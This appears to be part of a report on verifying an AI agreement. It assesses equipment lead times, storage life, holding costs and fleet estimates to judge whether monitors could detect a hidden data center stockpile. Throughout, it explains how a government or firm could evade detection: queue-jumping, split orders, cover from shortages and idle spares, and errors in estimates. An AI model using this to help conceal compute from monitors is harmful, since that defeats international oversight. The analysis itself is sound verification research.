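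Patrick Tarver, who owns the transformer broker Bolt Electrical, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He blames the delays on utilities' lists of approved vendors, which exclude less familiar suppliers. Tarver has a commercial interest in making these claims, and he starts counting after the initial design work, whereas Wood Mackenzie counts from receipt of the order. POWER magazine notes that utilities have legitimate reasons for their rules, such as testing and cybersecurity. But a party building a secret stockpile might not follow those rules, so its wait could be closer to Tarver's estimate than to the average for utilities.

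### The Johns Hopkins estimates for 2030

The shortage may get worse before the new factories relieve it. In a November 2026 study in *Cell Reports Sustainability*, Yao and Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University estimated how much grid equipment the United States could obtain each year until 2030.

They began with the equipment that new power plants, data centers and other loads would need, and added replacements for equipment that wears out. They then multiplied the required capacity by the tons of copper, steel and other materials in each unit of capacity. They compared the result with the materials that equipment makers could expect to get, based on trade and industry data, and counted any gap as a shortfall.

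| Scenario | Shortfall in 2030, all grid equipment | Shortfall in 2030, grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth in demand | 16.0% | None |
| High growth | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth, with 70% less material from less predictable trading partners | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| High growth, with closer monitoring that lets existing transformers carry more load | 22.3% | 5.0% |

Copper becomes the limiting material in 2027 in both growth scenarios. Data-center transformers, which the study treats as a separate class, run short much earlier. Even with moderate growth, their supply would fall 49.5 percent short of demand in 2027 and 40.2 percent short in 2030.

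Data center developers might still be able to buy transformers. The model allocates scarce materials to grid transformers first and data centers last, but Yao and Dvorkin caution that this order is an assumption. Dvorkin expects the opposite in practice. He told Fortune that transformers will go first to whoever pays the highest premium, and asked whether that would be a small utility or a big data center company. A well-funded stockpiler would probably do better than it does in the model.

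The model also leaves out factory capacity, prices and existing inventories. Limited factory capacity could make the real shortage worse, while high prices could ease it by encouraging production or reducing demand. Yao and Dvorkin describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, but Dvorkin has sounded more certain in interviews. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), he calls transformer shortages likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth in demand, although the moderate scenario shows no shortage of grid transformers.

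### American and Chinese buyers

American buyers depend heavily on foreign factories. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimates that imports made up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025 and half the supply of distribution transformers. Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the biggest suppliers of high-power units for AI data centers, according to Tom's Hardware, but US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. Many of the 8,000 are probably much smaller than 100 MVA.

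This source of supply may now shrink. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* that new US restrictions on foreign-made equipment for the bulk power system could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since 2025. American buyers would then compete for fewer production slots. Reliance on imports does help a verifier, because both the exporting and the importing country normally keep customs records of each shipment.

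A Chinese buyer can order at home, where a purchase may leave no customs record. China has about 60 percent of the world's transformer production capacity, according to CCTV News' *中国电力装备提质出海 特种变压器海外订单迎井喷增长* (2026), a report based on data from the China Electricity Council, an industry association. China Daily attributes the figure to the IEA and describes the industry as a mix of large state-owned companies and private firms.

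But that capacity is busy. In April, SMM's *Transformer Makers in China See Booming Exports* (2026) reported that factories in several regions were running at full capacity, some with production scheduled into 2027. Caixin Global's *China's Power Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) reported that delivery schedules at the top makers ran past 2027. In December, CCTV News quoted Hao Yingjie, the China Electricity Council's secretary-general, as saying that many orders for data-center transformers were scheduled into 2027 or later. He also said that transformer exports in the first ten months of 2026 were worth 64.2 billion yuan, 23 percent more than a year earlier.

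These schedules suggest a wait of one to two years, which is shorter than the US average. NPC Electric's *Global Rush for Chinese Power Transformers*, a manufacturer's marketing page, gives the same range. Chinese makers also have trouble raising output quickly because the industry depends on accumulated technical experience, as Zhang Xiaojin explains in SunSirs' *Global Transformer Shortage Widens as China Firms Ramp Up Production*.

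All of this evidence concerns commercial orders, many of them for export. Nobody appears to have published lead times for purchases by the Chinese government. If the government told a state-owned manufacturer to build a few transformers ahead of other orders, the wait could fall toward the 30 to 60 weeks that buyers faced before the shortage. The large transformers for the example site would take up a tiny share of the country's output, so the delay to other customers might go unnoticed.

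The US government can also move some orders forward under the Defense Production Act, which lets it prioritize contracts it considers necessary for national defense. But the law applies only to companies under US jurisdiction, and most of the country's power transformers come from factories abroad. A private company in either country would have to pay a premium or wait.

### Applying the timing rule

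The table shows when equipment ordered in early December 2026 would arrive under different assumptions.

| Equipment and buyer | Lead time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear, US average | 44 weeks | October 2027 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformer, US average | 46 weeks | October 2027 |
| Power transformer, buyer who can skip the queue | 30–60 weeks | July 2027 to January 2028 |
| Power transformer, commercial order from a Chinese maker | 12–24 months | December 2027 to December 2028 |
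| Power transformer, US average | 128 weeks | May 2029 |
| Generator step-up transformer, US average | 144 weeks | September 2029 |
| Largest power transformers, longest reported wait | 5 years | December 2031 |

Suppose the reference date is in June 2028, 18 months after the orders. An American company with average lead times would have its switchgear and building-level transformers but would still be waiting for its large transformers. A government that could skip the queue would have all three. Long lead times therefore protect the agreement mainly against buyers who have to wait in line, and governments are the buyers most able to avoid waiting. For a cautious estimate, drafters should assume that a determined government can get a large transformer in about a year, whatever the market average is.

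An early reference date helps only if a government has not already started buying. It may begin to expect an agreement long before formal talks, and other governments will not know when it did. It may also have outstanding orders that it placed for ordinary reasons. Transformers that a state-owned utility ordered in 2025 could arrive in 2027, and the government could send some to a hidden site. It could also use equipment already in warehouses without waiting for a manufacturer.

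A party that runs out of time can still have most of a stockpile. In the June 2028 example, the American company would have only two or three large transformers left to obtain. It might not need even those if it could use a site where a substation already supplied an intermediate voltage. A monitor can use the timing rule to identify which purchases it might still see, but a project that lacks one of those items might still go ahead.

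### Scarcity as an obstacle and as cover

A shortage gives monitors more time to notice an order for a large transformer. An order with a 128-week lead time stays in the manufacturer's backlog of undelivered orders for nearly two and a half years. If monitoring began in 2028 and gave inspectors access to manufacturers' order books, they could still find an undelivered order from December 2026.

Manufacturers also learn a lot about their customers. Schwartz describes buyers who commit to purchases years ahead, stating the voltages and capacities they will need, and then meet the manufacturer 16 weeks before production to settle the details. Suppliers can be selective when demand is high, and buyers with close supplier relationships have had fewer delays. A buyer with no history and no obvious project might struggle to get into the queue, and several people at the manufacturer would know about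 the request.

But the shortage has also made early buying normal. The Next Web reports that some utilities now order speculatively and pay to reserve factory production slots long before anyone approves the project. It also cites analysts who warn that buyers may be placing duplicate orders with several suppliers, which makes the true backlog hard to estimate. According to Global Data Center Hub, developers order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. Its example is Chevron, which ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before signing a contract with Microsoft for the electricity they would generate. If an inspector finds an order with no site attached, the buyer may be stockpiling or may just be taking ordinary precautions.

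Canceled and delayed projects add to the confusion, because their owners may have unused equipment and could truthfully say that their plans had changed. Tom's Hardware cites a Sightline Climate estimate that about 12 GW of US data-center capacity was due to open in 2026 but that only a third of it was under active construction. If developers had already ordered transformers for a tenth of the remaining 8 GW or so, equipment for about 800 MW would be waiting for a site, enough for five sites like the example.

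The example site's needs are also small compared with the market. Yao and Dvorkin's figures for moderate growth imply that US data centers will need about 11,700 MVA of their own transformers in 2027. The example site would need 164 MVA, or 1.4 percent of that. A site with a million H100-equivalents, using a 2026 mix of chips, would need about 1,050 MVA, or 9 percent. An order that large would be easier to notice if it went to one manufacturer than if the buyer divided it among several. Sales can also rise sharply without any stockpiling. The US supplier Hubbell's sales to data centers grew by more than 80 percent in a year, according to *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026).

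For a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, high demand for electrical equipment would probably do more to hide a buyer's orders than to delay them. Most of the equipment is available within about a year, and the two or three large transformers the site needs would add little to a crowded market. Shortages would be a bigger obstacle for a much larger site or for a party trying to supply several sites at once, especially if the equipment had to come from abroad.

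If the shortage eased and lead times shortened, a party could complete a stockpile sooner. It would also have less reason to buy years ahead, so an order for transformers with no project behind it would be harder to explain.

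## How long stored equipment stays usable

A party that buys equipment years ahead has to keep it in working order until it builds the site. Stored equipment can deteriorate, and even equipment kept in perfect condition can become unsuitable for the building or the computers.

### Oil-filled transformers

Paper insulates the windings of a large transformer, and the surrounding oil adds insulation and carries away heat. The paper largely determines how long the transformer lasts, because replacing it means rebuilding the windings. Prolec GE Waukesha's *General Maintenance, Life Extension Considerations & Spare Transformer Management* (2024), a manufacturer's presentation, lists heat, water and oxygen as the three biggest threats to a transformer.

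Heat hardly matters in a warehouse. The presentation's formula for insulation life implies that

ageing rate relative to 110°C = exp(15,000 ÷ 383 − 15,000 ÷ (T + 273)),

where T is the temperature in °C of the hottest part of the winding and 383 is 110°C in kelvins. At 20°C the rate is about 0.000006, so a year in storage ages the paper as much as three minutes at 110°C. The formula is meant for operating temperatures, so the exact figure means little at 20°C, but heat is clearly not what would ruin a stored transformer.

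Water is the main danger to a stored transformer. If damp air leaks into the tank, the paper insulation absorbs moisture, which weakens it and makes it age faster once the transformer is running. The IEEE limits quoted in *Moisture in Insulation Paper* allow the equivalent of 3 percent water in the paper of transformers up to 69,000 volts, but only 1.25 percent at 230,000 volts and above. The example site's large transformers therefore need more careful storage than its building-level ones. Testing the oil measures the paper's dampness only indirectly, because the oil makes up 90 percent of the insulation's weight but holds about 1 percent of the water.

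Prolec GE Waukesha bases its storage advice on the time since the transformer left the factory:

- **Less than 90 days:** the owner can leave the oil out and fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen at slightly above atmospheric pressure.
- **90 days to 18 months:** the owner should fill the tank with oil and keep detached parts under cover.
- **18 months or longer:** the owner should assemble the transformer fully, fill it with oil and maintain it as if it were in service. That includes testing the oil every year and the windings every one to three years.

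Smaller units need similar care. Howard's *Small Power Substation Transformers* (2006) recommends storing them assembled, with pressurized nitrogen above the fluid to keep moist air out of the tank. *How to Store Transformers*, by the supplier Maddox, advises making a storage plan for any transformer below 69,000 volts that will sit unused for six months or more.

Norway's grid operator, Statnett, stores its spares in much the same way. It rented a warehouse for four large transformers bought for delivery between 2013 and 2015, according to T&D World's *Statnett Transforms System Security*. Statnett fills the tanks with oil and keeps most of the detached parts in insulated containers with heating and humidity-controlled fans.

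Evidence about much longer storage is thin. In the engineering forum post *Power transformer testing intervals for spare transformers*, Charlie.A asked how to test a 40 MVA transformer that was about 17 years old and had never been in service. Its owner had kept it sealed, with oil in the tank and nitrogen above it. Some owners evidently keep transformers that long, but the post does not show whether this one still worked.

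Before switching on a stored transformer, the owner needs to check that it is dry and undamaged. Prolec GE Waukesha looks for less than 15 parts per million of water in the oil, or no more than 1 percent moisture in the insulation if the unit was stored without oil. Engineers also measure how the windings respond to signals at many frequencies and compare the result with a factory measurement, because a change can mean the windings moved in transit. A transformer that has absorbed moisture in storage may be recoverable. Hammond Power Solutions' *What should be done if a transformer has been exposed to moisture* suggests blowing hot, dry air over it for 24 hours or more, or baking it in an industrial oven.

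Long-term storage makes a large transformer harder to move. The owner may have to drain the oil and remove parts for transport, then refit the parts and refill the oil at the site. T&D World reports that three of Statnett's spares have transport weights of 150 to 250 tonnes and that Statnett allows up to four weeks to install one. The example site's 100 MVA units would be lighter but would still need special vehicles. A 3 MVA transformer can travel on an ordinary truck with its oil inside.

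### Switchgear and relays

Moisture damages switchgear by corroding metal and by letting current leak across damp insulators. Manufacturers set short limits on how long switchgear can stay in its shipping crate. Siemens tells owners of one medium-voltage model to check for condensation every four weeks, and to unpack the switchgear and move it to a closed room after six months, or after 12 with special packing. For a related model, *Installation and Operating Instructions 8DA10* sets a six-month limit in crates that rely on bags of drying agent. These limits apply to the packaging, not to the lifespan of the switchgear itself.

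Schneider Electric recommends storing switchgear in a clean, climate-controlled space with relative humidity of 75 percent or less, and warns against storing even outdoor-rated switchgear outdoors. For damp storage, GE recommends about 300 watts of heating in each section (one cabinet in a row). If the example site's switchgear had 400 sections, heating them all would take 120 kW, which is a thousandth of what the finished site would draw and too little to make a warehouse stand out in electricity records.

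Some medium-voltage switchgear contains an insulating gas, often sulfur hexafluoride, in sealed steel housings. Manufacturers commonly specify leakage of no more than 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent over a decade. A damaged seal is a bigger concern, and a pressure check will reveal it.

The electronic relays that detect faults need occasional power in storage because they contain electrolytic capacitors, whose insulating layer slowly breaks down without voltage. *Storage of SEL Equipment*, a relay manufacturer's guide (Norheim and Schwartz, 2004; updated 2025), recommends switching relays on for an hour at least once every three years and charging stored lead-acid batteries at least once a year. Relays and batteries are small enough to replace separately, so a failed relay does not make the whole switchboard useless.

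### Chillers and coolant distribution units

Chillers are harder to store because they combine pressurized refrigerant, moving parts, thin metal coils and electronics. Trane does not recommend or support storing its 150- to 550-ton Ascend chillers for more than 730 days after manufacture (*Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Ascend Air-Cooled Chiller*, 2026). It tells owners to check the pressure in the refrigerant circuits at least every three months and to inspect for rust, rodents and moisture in the control panel. If storage will exceed 180 days, they should also drain all the water and prevent condensation under the cover. YORK applies separate long-term storage rules to its screw chillers after six months.

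An owner with skilled technicians could probably still use a chiller stored past Trane's two-year limit by replacing seals, recharging the refrigerant and repairing the electronics, but would have to do so without the manufacturer's support. To keep the warranty, Trane requires customers to have its own staff or an authorized agent start up each chiller, with two weeks' notice. Start-up records could therefore help a monitor find chillers that went into storage before an agreement, unless the owner gave up the warranty.

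Corrosion or dirt can block the narrow passages of a coolant distribution unit's heat exchanger. Vertiv (2026) specifies that its CoolChip CDU2300 be stored for less than six months, after which it needs preventive maintenance. The unit ships with nitrogen in its fluid circuit to keep out contamination, and the owner must store it upright in a clean, dry, frost-free warehouse. With regular servicing, it could probably last several years, but the computers it was designed to cool may change sooner.

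### When working equipment no longer fits

A large transformer has to match the voltage and frequency of the local grid. A unit designed for 60 hertz will overheat on a 50-hertz grid at the same voltage, because the magnetic field in its core becomes too strong. The building must also have room for the transformer and a floor that can bear its weight.

Buyers can reduce this problem by ordering flexible designs. T&D World reports that Statnett's spares can connect to a 300,000-volt or 420,000-volt grid. One can replace any of 16 transformers, partly because its oil reservoir can go in three positions. A party planning a hidden site has a further advantage over a utility because it can choose a site that suits the transformers it already has. The mismatch limits where it can build but may not stop it from building. An inspector who finds unusually flexible transformers with no assigned site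 should ask what they are for, although utilities have good reasons to buy them as spares.

Changes inside the data center mainly affect the equipment closest to the chips. Racks today typically distribute power internally at about 50 volts DC. A 600 kW rack would need 12,000 amperes at that voltage but only 750 at 800 volts, so designers of very dense racks want the higher voltage. A 3 MVA transformer can supply 23 racks of 120 kW but only four of 600 kW, so a switchboard bought in 2024 might have too many small breakers and too few large ones.

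A party with 800-volt racks could keep using its stored transformers by adding converters beside the racks, but it might have to buy the converters after monitoring began. A site that supplied 800 volts from a central converter would need fewer of the stored switchboards, but its cooling equipment would still need some alternating current. Trane's *Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Coolant Distribution Unit* (2025), for example, describes a coolant distribution unit that runs on 380 to 480 volts of alternating current.

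Trane rates the same unit at up to 1,350 kW of cooling, enough for 11 racks of 120 kW but only two of 600 kW. Fans and air handlers bought for air-cooled computers cannot cool dense liquid-cooled racks by themselves, but a party could keep using them by placing cooling racks beside the computers, as Meta does. Old chillers can still cool the water for newer racks. They make it colder than necessary, which wastes electricity, but that might not deter a government.

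Environmental rules can also make equipment obsolete. From 2026, the European Union's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases bars operators, with some exceptions, from putting new switchgear of up to 24,000 volts into service if it uses these gases, which include sulfur hexafluoride. Even if a party willing to break an AI agreement ignored such a rule, a supplier or electrician might still follow it.

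The storage lives below are estimates based on the manufacturers' upkeep rules and the few known cases. They assume good indoor storage for equipment that needs it.

| Equipment | Probable storage life | Most likely reason it becomes unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MVA transformers | More than a decade | Wrong grid voltage or frequency |
| 3 MVA transformers | More than a decade | Wrong input or output voltage |
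| Medium-voltage switchgear | About a decade, with new relays if needed | Wrong voltage, or rules on insulating gas |
| Low-voltage switchboards | About a decade | Denser racks and direct current |
| Chillers | Two years with manufacturer support, perhaps five with an overhaul | Warmer cooling water |
| Coolant distribution units | Several years with regular servicing | Denser racks, within two to four years |

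### The yearly cost of holding the example site's equipment

The prices below are round assumptions, not quotations. According to T&D World, Statnett paid $10.5 million for four spare transformers with a combined capacity of 870 MVA, or about $12,000 per MVA. Applying the 77 percent rise in US prices since 2019 brings that to about $21,000 per MVA, or $2.1 million for a 100 MVA unit. The table uses $3 million for a large transformer because a 100 MVA unit is smaller than Statnett's, and smaller transformers usually cost more per MVA.

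| Equipment | Quantity | Assumed price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MVA transformers | 3 | $3 million | $9.0 million |
| 3 MVA transformers | 55 | $200,000 | $11.0 million |
| Low-voltage switchboards | 55 | $250,000 | $13.8 million |
| Medium-voltage switchgear lineups | 18 | $600,000 | $10.8 million |
| 500-ton chillers | 74 | $400,000 | $29.6 million |
| Coolant distribution units | 82 | $150,000 | $12.3 million |
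| All equipment | | | $86.5 million |

The largest yearly cost is the return forgone on the money tied up in the equipment. At 5 percent interest, a plausible rate for a government, this is $4.3 million. For a company that expects a 10 percent return, it is $8.7 million.

Storage space costs much less. The switchgear, coolant distribution units and loose parts might need 2,000 square meters of warehouse, at an assumed $150 per square meter a year. The transformers and chillers can stand outdoors on about 5,000 square meters of yard, at $20 per square meter. The warehouse and yard together cost $400,000 a year. Heating the switchgear adds about $100,000 if electricity costs 10 cents per kWh. If testing and maintenance cost 1 to 2 percent of the purchase price, the total is roughly $6 million to $11 million a year.

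That total leaves out the equipment's loss in value. Replacing the chillers and coolant distribution units every five years would add an average of $8.4 million a year. A stockpiler would save money by storing only the transformers and switchgear and buying the cooling equipment later, but a monitor might see those purchases.

Holding only the electrical equipment would cost about $3 million to $6 million a year, or $30 million to $60 million over a decade. GAO found that the cost of buying and transporting large transformers keeps some American utilities from holding spares. But the example site's 100,000 H100 chips would cost far more, $2.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each.

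## How much equipment already exists

A verifier could look for a stockpile by estimating all the equipment in a country, subtracting what the country has declared, and investigating the remainder. This works only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the stockpile. The example site uses 156 MW and needs 164 MVA of transformers, and public estimates of existing equipment are not nearly accurate enough to detect a stockpile of that size.

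### Data center power capacity

Analysts estimate existing data center capacity by either adding up the sites they know about or working backward from electricity use. The published totals differ by almost half. The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, puts world capacity at 67.7 GW and US capacity at 29.2 GW, according to Particle.news' *AI Data Centres Now Take 6% of Power in US and UK*. The property firm JLL expects roughly 100 GW of new capacity between 2026 and 2030 (*2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, 2026). Area Development (2026), a magazine about choosing business locations, describes this as effectively doubling the installed base, which would put existing capacity at about 100 GW too.

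Electricity use provides a check on these totals:

capacity in GW = yearly consumption in TWh × 1,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ load factor

IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 GW. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically have a load factor (average power use as a share of the maximum) of 60 to 80 percent. If all data centers did, the world had 59 to 79 GW of data center capacity in 2024. Ordinary data centers may run further below their maximum, in which case capacity was higher.

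The table extends this calculation to later years. The United States accounted for 45 percent of data centre electricity consumption in 2024 and China for 25 percent, according to IEA figures reported by NS Energy. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that world use grew by 17 percent that year. In the table, world and Chinese capacity are also assumed to grow by 17 percent in 2026.

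| Calculated capacity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 59–79 GW | 69–92 GW | 81–108 GW |
| United States | 27–36 GW | 31–60 GW | 40–77 GW |
| China | 15–20 GW | 17–23 GW | 20–27 GW |

The US range is wide because the sources give different figures for consumption. Canary Media cites a report that puts American data centers' use at nearly 313 TWh in 2025. Applying the IEA's world growth rate to its US figure for 2024 gives 219 TWh. An annual use of 313 TWh averages 36 GW, which is more than the IDCA's figure of 29.2 GW for US capacity. Data centers can't use more power on average than their maximum, so the two figures must cover different sites or one of them is wrong. For 2026, the table adds the growth of nearly 30 percent that Goldman Sachs reported for the year to late November, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand*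 (2026).

Fewer sources cover China. The IDCA finds that the United States and four other countries hold 69 percent of world capacity, or about 47 GW. If China is one of those four, it has less than 17.5 GW, which is below the calculated range for 2026.

The IEA bases its model mainly on industry projections of server shipments, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about current electricity consumption. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives load factors and installed capacity by region, which a drafter could use in place of the 60 to 80 percent assumed here. But estimates based on electricity use cannot count equipment stored in warehouses, because it draws no power.

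### The share used for AI

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would require about 30 GW. It takes quarterly sales by the five largest manufacturers, multiplies them by each chip's rated power, and multiplies the result by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The 2.5 comes from a data center with Nvidia GB200s. The example site's H100s need about 2.2 times their rated power, and using that multiplier for every chip would lower the total to 27 GW.

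The estimate leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, and it relies partly on extrapolated sales for the end of 2025. It also includes chips that buyers had not yet installed, and the transformers those chips will eventually need may not have existed when the chips were sold.

Thirty GW is 30 to 44 percent of the published world totals. Gartner's estimate of AI servers' share of data center electricity is lower, at roughly 20 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the gap arises because Gartner measures consumption over a whole year, while Epoch AI measures what all the chips could draw at year's end, after rapid growth.

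Chip sales show how much AI capacity exists but not where it is. Epoch AI records locations in its list of sites and their owners. The list covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent, across 86 sites.

Epoch AI's list has since grown to 96 sites with 19.6 GW of facility power. Those sites hold 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they also account for 44 percent of its power, the world total is about 45 GW, and about 25 GW is at sites not on the list. That is equal to 160 example sites. Nearly all of this unlisted capacity is presumably in ordinary data centers, but an outsider could not tell from public information which of it is.

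Epoch AI's measurements of individual sites are uncertain too. When it infers power from cooling equipment in satellite images, the true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, so a site that appears to use 156 MW might use anywhere from 78 to 312 MW. Epoch AI has also warned, according to 404 Media, that it may miss many data centers below 100 MW. The example site is above that size, and outsiders can measure sites like it when nobody hides them. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

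### Transformers

Data centers own only a small part of the world's transformers. A party could divert equipment from the rest of the grid, so a verifier would need to know the size of the whole fleet. Utilities keep registers of their transformers, and the combined registers of a party's utilities would be far better evidence than the estimates below, which only indicate the scale.

If a fleet is stable,

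fleet = yearly replacements × average life.

Data Centre Magazine's *How Data Centres Should Approach Transformer Procurement* reports that the US grid replaces about 74 GW of three-phase transformers a year. If transformers last 30 to 40 years, the fleet would be about 2,200 to 3,000 GVA (1 GVA is 1,000 MVA). If the fleet has been growing, it would be larger than this, because the units now wearing out were installed decades ago, when the grid was smaller.

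Generating capacity gives another rough estimate of transformer capacity. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that 2,600 GW of proposed US power and storage projects are waiting for connections, more than twice the installed capacity, which must therefore be below 1,300 GW. Most electricity passes through one transformer at the power plant and at least two more on its way to a customer. If installed capacity is 1,200 GW, three stages at a power factor of 0.95 come to about 3,800 GVA. This figure includes small household transformers, which the other estimate leaves out, but assumes no spare capacity.

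So the US fleet is probably at least 2,200 to 3,800 GVA. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If its fleet is 2 to 2.5 times as large, it has 4,400 to 9,500 GVA. This range is even less certain because China may use more or fewer transformers per unit of electricity.

Estimates of yearly additions are no better. Data Centre Magazine says that data centers will need 74 GW of three-phase transformers in 2026, the same amount as the grid replaces. Yao and Dvorkin's moderate-growth scenario implies only 11.7 GVA for US data centers in 2027. The larger number may include data centers abroad, or count the same load more than once when its power passes through several transformers. The article also promotes the supplier Maddox, which benefits if buyers expect a shortage. If the two numbers are taken as a range for data center demand, US replacements and data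 centers together would take 86 to 148 GVA a year, before other new demand. Even the low end would be enough for more than 500 example sites. Scaling by electricity again gives roughly 170 to 370 GVA a year for China.

### Large cooling equipment

There seems to be no public count of large chillers, but the power of data centers gives a rough limit on their cooling needs. Epoch AI's sites use 1.3 times as much power in total as their computers do, so 68 to 100 GW of data centers would contain 52 to 77 GW of computers, which need about 15 to 22 million tons of cooling. If chillers did all of it, the world's data centers would have the equivalent of 30,000 to 44,000 chillers of 500 tons each, not counting spares. The real number may be lower because many sites use outdoor air or evaporation for some of their cooling.

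Gartner forecasts that cooling systems will use 195 TWh in 2026 (also reported by Tom's Hardware), an average of 22 GW. If each ton of cooling takes about 1 kW of electricity, a round assumption, 22 million tons are running on average. The match with the earlier estimate is encouraging but could be luck, because the electricity needed per ton varies greatly. The IEA finds that cooling takes about 7 percent of the electricity in efficient large data centers and over 30 percent in less efficient company-owned ones.

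Chillers in hospitals, offices and factories would add much more. If data centers had about 10 percent of all chillers, the same as their share of Trane's sales, the total would be 150 to 220 million tons. These chillers would be hard to count from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and that the small fans on air-cooled chillers show clearly only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

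Far fewer large coolant distribution units exist. The AI total of about 45 GW implies 34 GW of computers. If half of those used 1.6 MW coolant distribution units, the world would have about 10,700 such units, and the example site's 82 would be 0.8 percent of them.

### Equipment that is idle for ordinary reasons

Utilities, suppliers and data center developers all hold equipment that has no immediate use, so a verifier who found unused transformers would still have to decide whether anyone was hiding something.

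Utilities keep spares because a failed transformer can take years to replace. Norway's grid operator bought four spares with a combined capacity of 870 MVA, more than five times what the example site needs. American utilities also share spares through a program run by the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, in which members agree to sell them to one another after an attack on the grid. The company Grid Assurance stores large transformers for its subscribers. If spares of all kinds amounted to 1 percent of the US fleet, they would total 22 to 38 GVA.

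Suppliers hold stock too. Maddox builds transformers before it has buyers for them and keeps thousands in yards around the United States, according to Data Centre Magazine. The stock includes pad-mounted, substation and dry-type (oil-free) units, so many of them would be too small for a data center. But 55 units would be less than 3 percent of a stock of 2,000. Maddox also lets customers buy transformers early and leave them in its yards until their sites are ready. Such a customer meets the definition of a stockpiler if it has no declared site that needs the equipment soon, even though its reasons may be purely commercial. A declaration covering only equipment on a party's own premises would miss these transformers.

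Data centers themselves contain many spares. Some install four power trains where three are enough, so a quarter of their building-level transformers are there for emergencies. If every data center did this, the world's 68 to 100 GW of data centers would include 24 to 35 GVA of spare transformers. Inspectors could count them at declared sites, but could not tell from satellite images or electricity records whether any were missing.

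Even projects on schedule hold idle equipment, because it has to arrive before the site can open. The average amount waiting is the amount delivered each year multiplied by the waiting time in years. About 16 GW of large data centers were due to open in 2026. If their transformers arrived six months before they were needed, equipment for 8 GW would be waiting on average. In Atlanta alone, developers had 2,882 MW under construction in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, an account of a property firm's market report.

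### What happened to the projects due in 2026

Delays increase the amount of idle equipment, but how much depends on which projects are late. In February, Sightline Climate (2026) expected 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 to be delayed beyond the end of the year. The forecast covered 16 GW in about 140 projects worldwide, although news coverage often applied it to the United States. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that 5 GW of the total was under construction and that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late.

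Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute the claim as it applies to the United States. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for those that developers build and lease out. They say two of these cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. In their view, Sightline Climate counted many speculative projects that had been announced but that nobody should have expected to open in 2026.

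*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed a similar forecast in July to a firm called Currence. Its figures are the same as Sightline Climate's (777 projects, 190 GW announced and 16 GW due in 2026), so it should not count as independent support.

Nobody appears to have published a tally of the original 140 projects by early December. The closest evidence is Goldman Sachs's estimate of nearly 30 percent growth in US capacity and demand, which would mean 9 to 18 GW of new capacity if the country started the year with 31 to 60 GW. Tom's Hardware had reported that about 12 GW was due in the United States over the whole year. The growth Goldman Sachs estimates is hard to reconcile with half of the year's capacity failing to open, although Goldman Sachs may be counting different sites.

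Many projects did run into trouble. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October, 76 of them linked to local opposition. The bank also predicted that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity would come online (Martucci 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Both findings can be true if most of the failed projects were at an early stage and sites already under construction continued to open.

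Projects that fail early leave little equipment behind. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers of speculative projects often have not ordered the equipment with the longest lead times. Projects that stall during construction are more likely to have some. At a Nebius data center in New Jersey, satellite images showed workers still installing chillers for the second half of a 50 MW building in December 2025, almost three months after an executive had said that delivery was imminent. Electrical equipment for that half could have sat unused in the meantime. SemiAnalysis has moved its estimate of first power at an Oracle campus in New Mexico from 2027 to 2029. If Oracle's transformers arrived on the original schedule, they would sit unused for about two years.

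If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW were delayed and a tenth of the delayed projects had their equipment, there would be enough idle equipment for 0.5 to 0.8 GW, or three to five example sites. If half of the delayed projects had it, there would be enough for 2.4 to 4 GW, or 15 to 26 sites. SemiAnalysis' view implies less idle equipment, but if even 5 percent of the 12 GW due in the United States were late and fully equipped, there would be enough for 600 MW, or nearly four sites.

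### How many hidden sites fit within the error

The number of example sites that an estimate could miss is

total × percentage error ÷ size of one site.

If the world total is 100 GW, a 1 percent error is 1 GW, or 6.4 sites of 156 MW. If the total is the IDCA's 67.7 GW, a 1 percent error equals 4.3 sites. The real uncertainty is much larger, since the two published totals differ by about 32 GW, or more than 200 sites.

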